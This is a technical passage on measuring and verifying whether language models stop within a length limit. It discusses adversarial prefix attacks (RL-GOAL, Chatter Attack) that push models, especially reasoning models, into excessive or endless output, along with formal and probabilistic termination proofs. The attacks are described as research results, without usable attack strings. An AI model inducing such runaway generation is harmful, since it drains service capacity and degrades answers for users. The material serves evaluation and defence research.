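On LLaMA-2-7B, random tokens account for most of the effect when the limit is one context window, but almost none of it when the limit is two. At the longer limit, the effect comes mostly from training.

Pythia's context window is 2,048 tokens. RL-GOAL more than tripled the share of outputs that reached this length, but the share that reached 16,384 tokens fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The attack therefore counts as a success if K is set at 2,048, but if K is set just below 16,384, the model produced fewer overlong outputs under attack than without it.

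LLaMA-2-13B-chat was the most resistant. It is tuned for conversation and is larger than the model RL-GOAL was trained against, but the experiment doesn't show which difference explains its resistance. Manu and colleagues did not test models with at least 30 billion parameters or context windows of at least 32,000 tokens.

### What a token cap hides

On Phi-3, RL-GOAL's outputs averaged 11,061 tokens, but the experiment cut off 46% of them at 16,384 tokens. The recorded lengths of those outputs are censored, meaning that they are only lower limits on the true lengths.

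The average is therefore also a lower limit. The outputs that stopped on their own averaged about 6,500 tokens. The overall average would have been about 12,700 if the others had stopped at 20,000 tokens, and about 49,500 if they had stopped at 100,000. The data are consistent with either possibility, and with outputs that never end.

Censoring does not affect the share of outputs longer than K, as long as K is no higher than the cap. For example, an output cut off at 16,384 tokens still exceeded 8,192. The median is also unaffected if fewer than half the outputs reach the cap. Both measures are better than the average for comparing attacks, especially across studies with different caps.

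### One overrun, or none in n samples

With random decoding, unlike greedy decoding, the same prompt can produce a ten-token answer on one run and ten thousand tokens on the next.

A single output longer than K tokens disproves the claim that the model always stops within K tokens on that prompt. Under plain sampling, the claim is false for every prompt, and proving this doesn't require running the model. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a sequence of K tokens with no stop token also has a probability above zero. The claim can be true only if the decoding rule discards unlikely tokens or the computer rounds their probabilities to zero.

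A more useful specification limits the probability of an overrun, for example to 1%. If a prompt's overrun probability is p, the chance of seeing no overrun in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 outputs without an overrun, p is probably below 1%. Manu and colleagues drew ten outputs for each EOGen prompt, and after ten without an overrun, p could still be 26%.

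This limit applies to one prompt at a time. For 95% confidence that the limits for 100 prompts all hold, 3/n becomes roughly 7.6/n, so each prompt needs about 760 outputs to bring its limit down to 1%. Pooling outputs across prompts limits only the average overrun rate. None of RL-GOAL's 1,000 runs on LLaMA-2-13B-chat reached the cap, which puts the 95% upper limit for such runs at about 0.3%. But each run drew a new prefix, and one of those prefixes might still overrun half the time.

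Sampling more outputs per prompt also lets an attack find overruns on more prompts. If each output has a 5% chance of overrunning the length limit, ten outputs have a 40% chance of including at least one overrun, and 100 have a 99.4% chance.

### Recovering an adversarial termination accuracy

To measure a language model's adversarial termination accuracy, a researcher has to fix the test prompts, the changes allowed to each, the limit K, the decoding rule and the search budget, including the number of outputs per candidate. The researcher then counts the prompts for which the search finds no output that exceeds K.

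*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. The test inputs are real questions, and the allowed change is a 20-token prefix. The attack targets reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and searches for prefixes that make a model keep returning to steps it has already written. One version uses gradients and another does not.

They report average lengths and do not count overruns, but an average and a cap together limit how few overruns there can have been. Let M be the average length, B the cap and p the share of outputs longer than K. Outputs within the limit have at most K tokens and the others at most B, so

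M ≤ pB + (1 − p)K, and therefore p ≥ (M − K)/(B − K).

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced an average of 14,797 tokens under attack, with greedy decoding and a cap of 16,384 tokens. By the formula, its output exceeded K = 8,192 tokens on at least 80.6% of the questions, so adversarial termination accuracy was at most about 19%.

Without the prefix, outputs averaged 424 tokens with random decoding. Every overrun is longer than 8,192 tokens, so at most 5.2% of these outputs were overruns.

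Raising the decoding temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, reduced the average length under attack from 14,984 tokens at 0.2 to 13,346 at 0.6 and 8,356 at 1.0. Miao and colleagues attribute the fall to random choices that occasionally break the pattern. At 1.0, the formula guarantees only that at least 2% of outputs overran, although the real share may be much higher.

### When a long answer is wanted

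A 500-word photograph caption is clearly too long, but a hard problem may need 5,000 tokens of reasoning. QwQ-32b, another model that Miao and colleagues tested, used an average of 3,007 tokens on unaltered competition-style maths problems and got 94.4% of them right. Under a 2,000-token limit, at least 7% of these normal outputs would count as overruns.

Longer answers can also be more accurate. When Miao and colleagues asked the smaller DeepSeek model to reason step by step on the same kind of problem, its average output length rose from 1,271 to 1,436 tokens and its accuracy from 92.5% to 96.3%. Their attack raised the length to 9,578 tokens and lowered accuracy to 16.4%. They attribute the drop mainly to outputs that reached the length cap before giving a final answer, so it is partly an effect of the cap.

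A specification should define the allowed changes to a prompt as carefully as the limit on output length. One comparison in the benchmark by Manu and colleagues uses prompts that explicitly ask for endless output, and 33.3% of Phi-3's outputs for these prompts reached 4,096 tokens. A model that writes at length on request is following its instructions, so a sensible specification would allow only changes that leave the task the same. However, nobody has an exact test for this when the change is a string of arbitrary tokens.

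Detecting excessive reasoning in a finished output is also difficult. Miao and colleagues used a second language model to label reasoning as normal or excessive, and it missed up to 65.6% of the attacked outputs. A program that looks for repeated text caught fewer than 5%, because these outputs repeat the same points in different words.

### Different ratios for the same output

Studies often summarise an attack with a single ratio, but they divide the output length by different quantities. Miao and colleagues report a ratio of 31.5 for the DeepSeek model on the GSM8K questions, dividing its average output under attack at the standard temperature, 13,346 tokens, by its normal output. Dividing instead by the 20 tokens that the attacker added gives a ratio of 667.

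Phi-3's responses to EOGen prompts averaged about 5,700 tokens. This is more than 800 times the length of any EOGen prompt, but only about five times the average length of its responses to ordinary instructions.

When an output's length is reported as a ratio to normal output, the ratio also depends on how long the normal output is. Miao and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, through its public interface.

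| Task | Normal output | Output under attack | Ratio | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 | 2,620 |
| GDPval, realistic office work | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0 | 3,815 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 | 7,310 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 | 9,336 |

The attack has its highest ratio on the easy maths problems, where it adds the fewest tokens. A cap on output length also allows higher ratios when the normal output is short. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, the ratio can reach 38.7 if the normal output has 424 tokens, but only 4.1 if it has 3,956, as QwQ-32b's normal output did on one collection.

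Manu and colleagues divide by the context window instead. This made sense for models with windows of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a window of a million tokens, so the 15,316 tokens in the last row would score about 0.015, far below the 0.66 that Phi-3 scores without any attack.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, warns that results are often impossible to compare, so it keeps each study's own measure. It reserves the term "worst case" for a maximum that has been proved or established exhaustively, since most studies only find inputs that happen to slow the model down.

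Gu and colleagues add that such a ratio alone can't show whether a service would fail, because that also depends on its spare capacity and how it shares resources between users. Miao and colleagues tested this on a simulated service, with attacks making up 10% of requests. The average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and generation slowed from 79 to 60 tokens a second. The wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice.

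### Proving bounds on the probability of stopping

The verifiers described so far work with networks whose input determines their output. When decoding is random, a verifier has to bound a probability instead. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for a single prompt by exploring the tree of possible responses. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished response, runs the model once to get the probabilities of all next tokens, and keeps a running total of the finished responses that meet or break the specification.

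The example below applies this idea to termination, with invented probabilities and K = 3. The first token is "Yes" with a probability of 0.7, "No" with 0.2 and "Well" with 0.1. After "Yes", the end token has a probability of 0.9, so the complete response "Yes" has a probability of 0.63. After "No", the end token has a probability of 0.4 and "but" has 0.6. After "No but", the end token has a probability of 0.25, and any other token makes the response exceed the limit.

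| Model has run on | Stopped in time | Overran | Unresolved | Probability of stopping in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| "Yes" | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 to 1 |
| "No" | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.71 to 1 |
| "No but" | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.74 to 0.91 |

After four runs, the probability of stopping in time is between 0.74 and 0.91, whatever the unresolved responses contain. Unlike the 3/n rule, these bounds involve no confidence level. If the specification required a probability of at least 0.95, they would already show that the model fails it.

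Wadhwa and colleagues applied their method to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The specifications concerned leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, and none limited the length of a response. The researchers capped responses at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other two tasks, and counted a response that reached the cap as complete. Verification took about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity.

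Many prompts remained undecided even at these lengths. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt safe if the response met the specification with at least 90% probability, and risky otherwise. For insecure code from the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, they proved 54 of 300 prompts safe and 103 risky, which left 143 undecided.

The method works with any rule that a program can check on a finished response, including a length limit. If a model nearly always gives one of a few short answers, adding up their probabilities would soon prove that it usually stops in time. Proving that a model is likely to overrun is much harder. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 32-token response has a probability of about 3%, but a particular 8,192-token response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁷⁵, and no computer could add up enough of these to reach even 1%.

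Repetitive outputs are an exception. If a model falls into a loop where each token has a probability of 0.99999, a single response of 8,192 tokens has a probability of 92%, and tracing that response once would prove that the prompt usually produces an overlong output. Many of the overlong translations from 2019 ended in repetition, but this method would not work for the varied reasoning that Miao and colleagues produced.

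In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute proven lower bounds on the probability of harmful output by exploring first the branches most likely to contain it. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower bound on this probability can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but never that it is safe. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues also sample outputs to obtain Clopper–Pearson intervals, which extend the reasoning behind the 3/n rule to cases with one or more violations.

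Miao and colleagues do derive a bound on length. If the end token's probability is at most q at each of the R steps that remain before the cap, the expected number of further steps is at least

(1 − (1 − q)ᴿ)/q.

With q = 0.0001 and R = 16,000, this is nearly 8,000 steps. But the condition must hold on every continuation the model could produce. Miao and colleagues assume this without proving it for any of their models, so the formula helps explain why their attack works but does not certify that a given prompt leads to long outputs.

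The proofs by Wadhwa and colleagues also cover only one exact prompt each. A bound for a maths question does not apply to the same question with a 20-token prefix, and there are far too many prefixes to check one by one. For sets of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw a random sample, verify each prompt in it, and calculate a confidence interval. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their email-address set were risky for every model. Such an estimate would not rule out that a single prompt could make a model produce an overlong output.

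## Termination without a length limit

The termination specifications so far have all included a length limit, so running the model for K steps was enough to check any one input. A specification might instead require only that the model eventually stops. This requirement is weaker, but showing that a model violates it is much harder.

If a captioner has a limit of 20 words and writes 25, it has broken the specification, whatever it writes afterwards. The same caption doesn't show that the captioner never stops, because the end token might come next. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* describes this as the difference between safety and liveness. A finite run can refute a safety property, such as "stops within 20 steps", but only an infinite run can refute a liveness property, such as "stops eventually", because any finite run might still continue in a way that satisfies it.

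A model that stops within K steps also stops eventually, so proofs carry over to the weaker specification, but counterexamples do not. In the earlier example of 100 test inputs, the verifier found 60 proofs and the attack found 25 counterexamples. That model could stop eventually on anywhere from 60% to 100% of the inputs.

### When a loop proves that a model never stops

A finite run can refute the claim that a deterministic system eventually stops if the system returns to exactly the same full state, meaning everything that affects its later steps. From then on, it must repeat the same steps forever.

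The full state of a recurrent decoder with greedy decoding consists of the hidden state and the token just chosen. In the digit captioner, that is 32 numbers and one token. If all of these are the same after step 43 as after step 40, the captioner will repeat those three steps forever.

Repeated words don't prove that a decoder will never stop, because they are only part of its state. Suppose a decoder keeps writing "the" while the end token's logit, which starts 3 below that of "the", rises by 0.01 at each step. The output looks like an endless loop, but the decoder stops after about 300 words.

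With random decoding, the same state can lead to a different token the next time, so returning to it doesn't prove that the model is in a loop. A transformer's state normally includes all the text so far, so it grows at every step and never repeats. However, if a program gives the transformer only the last 1,000 tokens at each step and discards everything else, those tokens are the full state. If the same 1,000 tokens then appeared again under greedy decoding, that would prove a loop.

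On a real computer, a recurrent decoder has a finite number of possible states, so if it never stops under greedy decoding, it must eventually repeat one. The repeat may take far too long to observe. With 32 bits for each number, the digit captioner's hidden state has about 10³⁰⁸ possible values.

### Decoding rules that exclude the end token

A model can assign the end token a reasonable probability at every step and still produce endless output, because many decoding rules ignore the less likely tokens. Suppose that at every step "the" has a probability of 0.5, "of" has 0.4 and the end token has 0.1. Plain sampling, which draws from all the tokens, stops after ten steps on average. Greedy decoding always picks "the" and never stops. Top-2 sampling, which draws only from the two most likely tokens, never stops either.

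Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. They call a decoding rule incomplete if it leaves some tokens out at each step. Greedy decoding, top-k sampling, beam search and nucleus sampling are all incomplete. Beam search keeps and extends the k best partial outputs, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold.

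They first show that common recurrent networks eventually stop with probability 1 under plain sampling. If the hidden values are bounded, the end token's probability always stays above some positive number ξ. The chance that the output lasts longer than t steps is then at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which approaches zero as t increases. If ξ is 0.001, for example, at most 0.7% of outputs last longer than 5,000 steps. However, no K is long enough to cover every possible output.

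Their main theorem is that some recurrent model stops with probability 1 under plain sampling but never stops under any rule that always excludes at least the least likely token. They prove it by constructing a network in which some hidden values stay positive whatever tokens it chooses. These values raise the logits of the ordinary tokens and lower that of the end token, so the end token is always the least likely.

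In exact arithmetic, such a network can write the same word for ever while its hidden values approach a limit, without returning to an earlier state. A search for loops would not detect this, but the proof doesn't need a loop.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists, so Welleck and colleagues also tested trained models. They trained two kinds of recurrent network on sentences from Wikipedia and had them continue ten-token openings. The table shows the percentage of outputs that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

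| Decoding rule | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Greedy | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Beam search, two partial outputs | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Beam search, four partial outputs | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Top-2 sampling | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| The same, with the end token always allowed | 0.04% | 0.01% |

The problem was more common in GPT-2, an early transformer language model. With greedy decoding, 37.91% of its outputs reached a limit of 500 tokens.

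These percentages, which Welleck and colleagues call non-termination ratios, measure only how often the models exceeded a length limit. The networks in the last row always allow the end token, which guarantees that they stop eventually with probability 1, yet a few of their outputs still reached 1,500 tokens. Welleck and colleagues attribute these cases to the finite limit. The greedy results are strong evidence of endless output, because the outputs were so much longer than anything in training, but they don't prove that the model would never stop for any particular opening.

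### An end token that must eventually win

Welleck and colleagues also redesigned how the model computes the end token's probability. At each step, their self-terminating model computes a factor between 0 and 1 − ε, where ε is a small number chosen before training. The probability of continuing is the product of all the factors so far, so at step t it is at most

(1 − ε)ᵗ.

Once the upper limit on the probability of continuing falls below one half, the end token must be the most likely token, so greedy decoding must choose it. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.505 at step 68 and 0.4998 at step 69, so the output ends by about step 69.

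This calculation does not depend on the input or on the trained weights, so it proves that the model stops within 69 steps on every input. The model's verified termination accuracy for K = 69 is therefore 100%, and no verifier is needed to show this. Beam search with k partial outputs needs at most about k more steps.

The table shows the results for greedy decoding with different values of ε. Lower perplexity is better.

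| ε | Must stop by about step | Reached 1,500 tokens: simple network | LSTM | Perplexity: simple network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 229.1 | 219.7 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 191.6 | 186.0 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 0.02% | 0.18% | 188.4 | 183.6 |
| Ordinary model | No limit | 12.35% | 1.48% | 186.4 | 178.2 |

With ε = 0.0001, a few outputs reached 1,500 tokens. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which allows up to about 6,932.

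A large ε makes the model worse at predicting text. With ε = 0.01, the model must give the end token a probability of at least 26% at step 30, even in the middle of a sentence. Under plain sampling, fewer than 1% of its outputs could last longer than 30 tokens. For GPT-2, Welleck and colleagues used ε = 0.0025, which guarantees that greedy decoding ends by about step 277. No greedy output reached 500 tokens, but perplexity rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

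### Letting the end token's probability fall again

In the self-terminating model, the end token's probability can only rise. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) point out in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* that this doesn't suit ordinary language. They give the example of two training sentences: "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." The end token should be fairly likely after "boy" and much less likely after the comma, but the self-terminating model doesn't allow that drop.

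Choi and colleagues require only that the end token's probability stay above 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε = 0.01, that probability could be 50% just after "boy" and then drop to about 6% at the next step. The lower limit still rises towards 1, so greedy decoding with the same ε ends by about step 69, as before.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 with this design and compared it with the ordinary version. Using greedy decoding, they counted how many outputs exceeded 1,000 tokens.

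| Model | Must stop by about step | Longer than 1,000 tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No limit | 27% | 20.72 |
| New design, ε = 0.0005 | 1,386 | 7% | 21.63 |
| New design, ε = 0.00001 | 69,315 | 23% | 20.69 |

The version with the best perplexity still exceeded 1,000 tokens in 23% of cases, and the difference from 27% is small compared with the variation between training runs. GPT-2 can handle only 1,024 tokens, so it cannot reach either deadline in the table. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 steps are too few to judge whether a model eventually stops, and suggest limits such as 100,000.

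For the smallest ε, the older design made long outputs more common. With nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.2, 73% of its outputs exceeded 1,000 tokens, compared with 25% for the ordinary model and 21% for the new design. Choi and colleagues suspect the cause is the older design's rule that the end token's probability can never fall. Under that rule the model cannot reverse an early increase, so training may push it to keep the probability very low from the start.

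### What a token cap guarantees

An operator can also cut the output off after a fixed number of tokens. This limits the length for every model, input and decoding rule without requiring any proof about the network.

A length cap does not guarantee a finished answer. The output may end mid-sentence, or a program that requested structured data may receive a list without its closing bracket. A reasoning model may reach the cap before giving a final answer, as happened under Miao and colleagues' attack.

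A self-terminating model has a similar weakness, because it must produce the end token at step 69 even if the sentence is incomplete. However, this rule applies during training, so the model can learn to finish earlier, whereas a cap added afterwards doesn't change what the model writes. If users need complete answers, the specification has to cover completeness, for example by requiring both an end token within K steps and an output that another program can read.

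### Always and eventually

Stopping is one of many conditions that involve time. Temporal logic is a formal language for such conditions, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The framework by Hosseini and colleagues checks whether agents with memory, such as a recurrent network that controls a robot, meet these conditions. The full state includes the agent's memory and its surroundings.

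If a specification covers a fixed number of steps and linear conditions can describe the agents and their surroundings, an integer program can in principle always determine whether the specification holds. Without a fixed number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This is because a recurrent network with exact arithmetic can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. The methods below therefore sometimes return "unknown".

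| Specification | How to prove it | How to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The condition always holds | Find an invariant | Find a violation within k steps |
| The condition eventually holds | Prove that it holds within k steps | Find a loop, or an invariant, in which it never holds |

An invariant here is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. The condition therefore always holds if it holds throughout the set, and never holds if it holds nowhere in the set. Welleck and colleagues' theorem can be read this way, since the states in which the chosen group of hidden values is positive form an invariant where the end token is never selected.

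One can also prove "eventually" without choosing k in advance. Giacobbe and colleagues train neural networks to serve as ranking functions, which assign each state a number that keeps falling until the condition holds and cannot fall forever. In one example, a counter rises by one at each step, and the circuit must give a signal when the counter reaches 60. The number of steps left falls each time, so the signal must come. A separate solver checks that the network's numbers fall in every case.

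Hosseini and colleagues' loop search, as printed, can report loops that don't exist. It computes all the states the system could be in at each time and reports a loop if the sets for two different times overlap. Suppose a system starts anywhere between 0 and 1.5 and adds 1 at each step. After one step it can be anywhere between 1 and 2.5. These sets overlap, so the algorithm would report that some run never passes 10. In fact, no run ever returns to an earlier value, and every run eventually passes 10. The test is valid if the system is deterministic and has a single starting state. Otherwise, a solver has to find one run that returns to its own earlier state.

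The pendulum experiments check whether a controller eventually swings a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. If their code uses the test as printed in the paper, some of the reported violations may not be real.

Their invariant search does not have this problem. They tested it on controllers that balance a pole on a moving cart, where the specification requires the pole to stay within a given angle and the cart to stay near the centre for ever. For a controller with two layers of 16 recurrent units, they found a proof in under 12 seconds at each of four angles. They established in less than three seconds that a controller with one layer of 16 units failed at every angle.

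A controller with 32 units was harder to verify. The researchers found an invariant for the smallest angle in 41 seconds, but the runs for two of the larger angles reached the 10,000-second time limit. Those two runs were unnecessary, because a pole that stays within a small angle also stays within a larger one. All these proofs apply to a simplified cart, since they replaced the trigonometric functions in its motion with piecewise linear approximations.

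Specifications with a fixed number of steps can also take a long time to check. Checking ten steps of a simulated moon lander, whose controller had two layers of 32 units, took between 396 and 553 seconds. This was about four times faster than the best earlier method, but a language model's outputs are much longer than ten steps. A greedy decoder built from ReLUs would fit the framework in principle, but Hosseini and colleagues did not test one.

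### Correct verdicts without valid evidence

Deciding whether ordinary computer programs stop raises the same difficulty. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether each of 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition would stop on every input. About a third of the programs would not.

If a model answered that a program might not stop, it also had to supply a witness, a graph describing a path that the program could follow forever. In one example, a variable starts between −5 and 5, and the program loops endlessly once the variable reaches 0. The witness had to describe how the variable reaches 0 and the cycle that follows, but it didn't have to list every value. A separate program, UAutomizer, then checked whether the path was possible.

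The best models were good at judging whether a program terminates. For programs that might not stop, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.97 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.96, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. But only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" verdicts and 40.7% of Claude's came with a valid witness.

Formatting errors caused few of these failures. GPT-5 made none, and Claude made them in about 5% of cases. Most rejected witnesses were well-formed graphs whose content UAutomizer did not accept. Sultan and colleagues used only this checker, while the competition uses several, so some rejected witnesses may have been valid. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

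In the competition, a correct "does not terminate" verdict earns a point only if it comes with a valid witness. A tool loses 16 points for wrongly reporting that a program might not stop, and 32 for wrongly reporting that it always stops.

Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler format, in which the model writes a formula for the inputs that make the program run forever, such as "x < 0 and y = 0". On 40 short programs, Claude's first answer was correct 87% of the time with formulas and 80% with graphs. On 40 programs with conditions involving squares or products, its first formula was correct about 77% of the time.

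The formulas are easier to read, but they are not proofs. To score them, the researchers used a solver to compare each one with a formula worked out by hand. Someone without that formula could not confirm that a program never stops when x is negative just by running it, because a program that has run for an hour with x = −1 might still stop a minute later.
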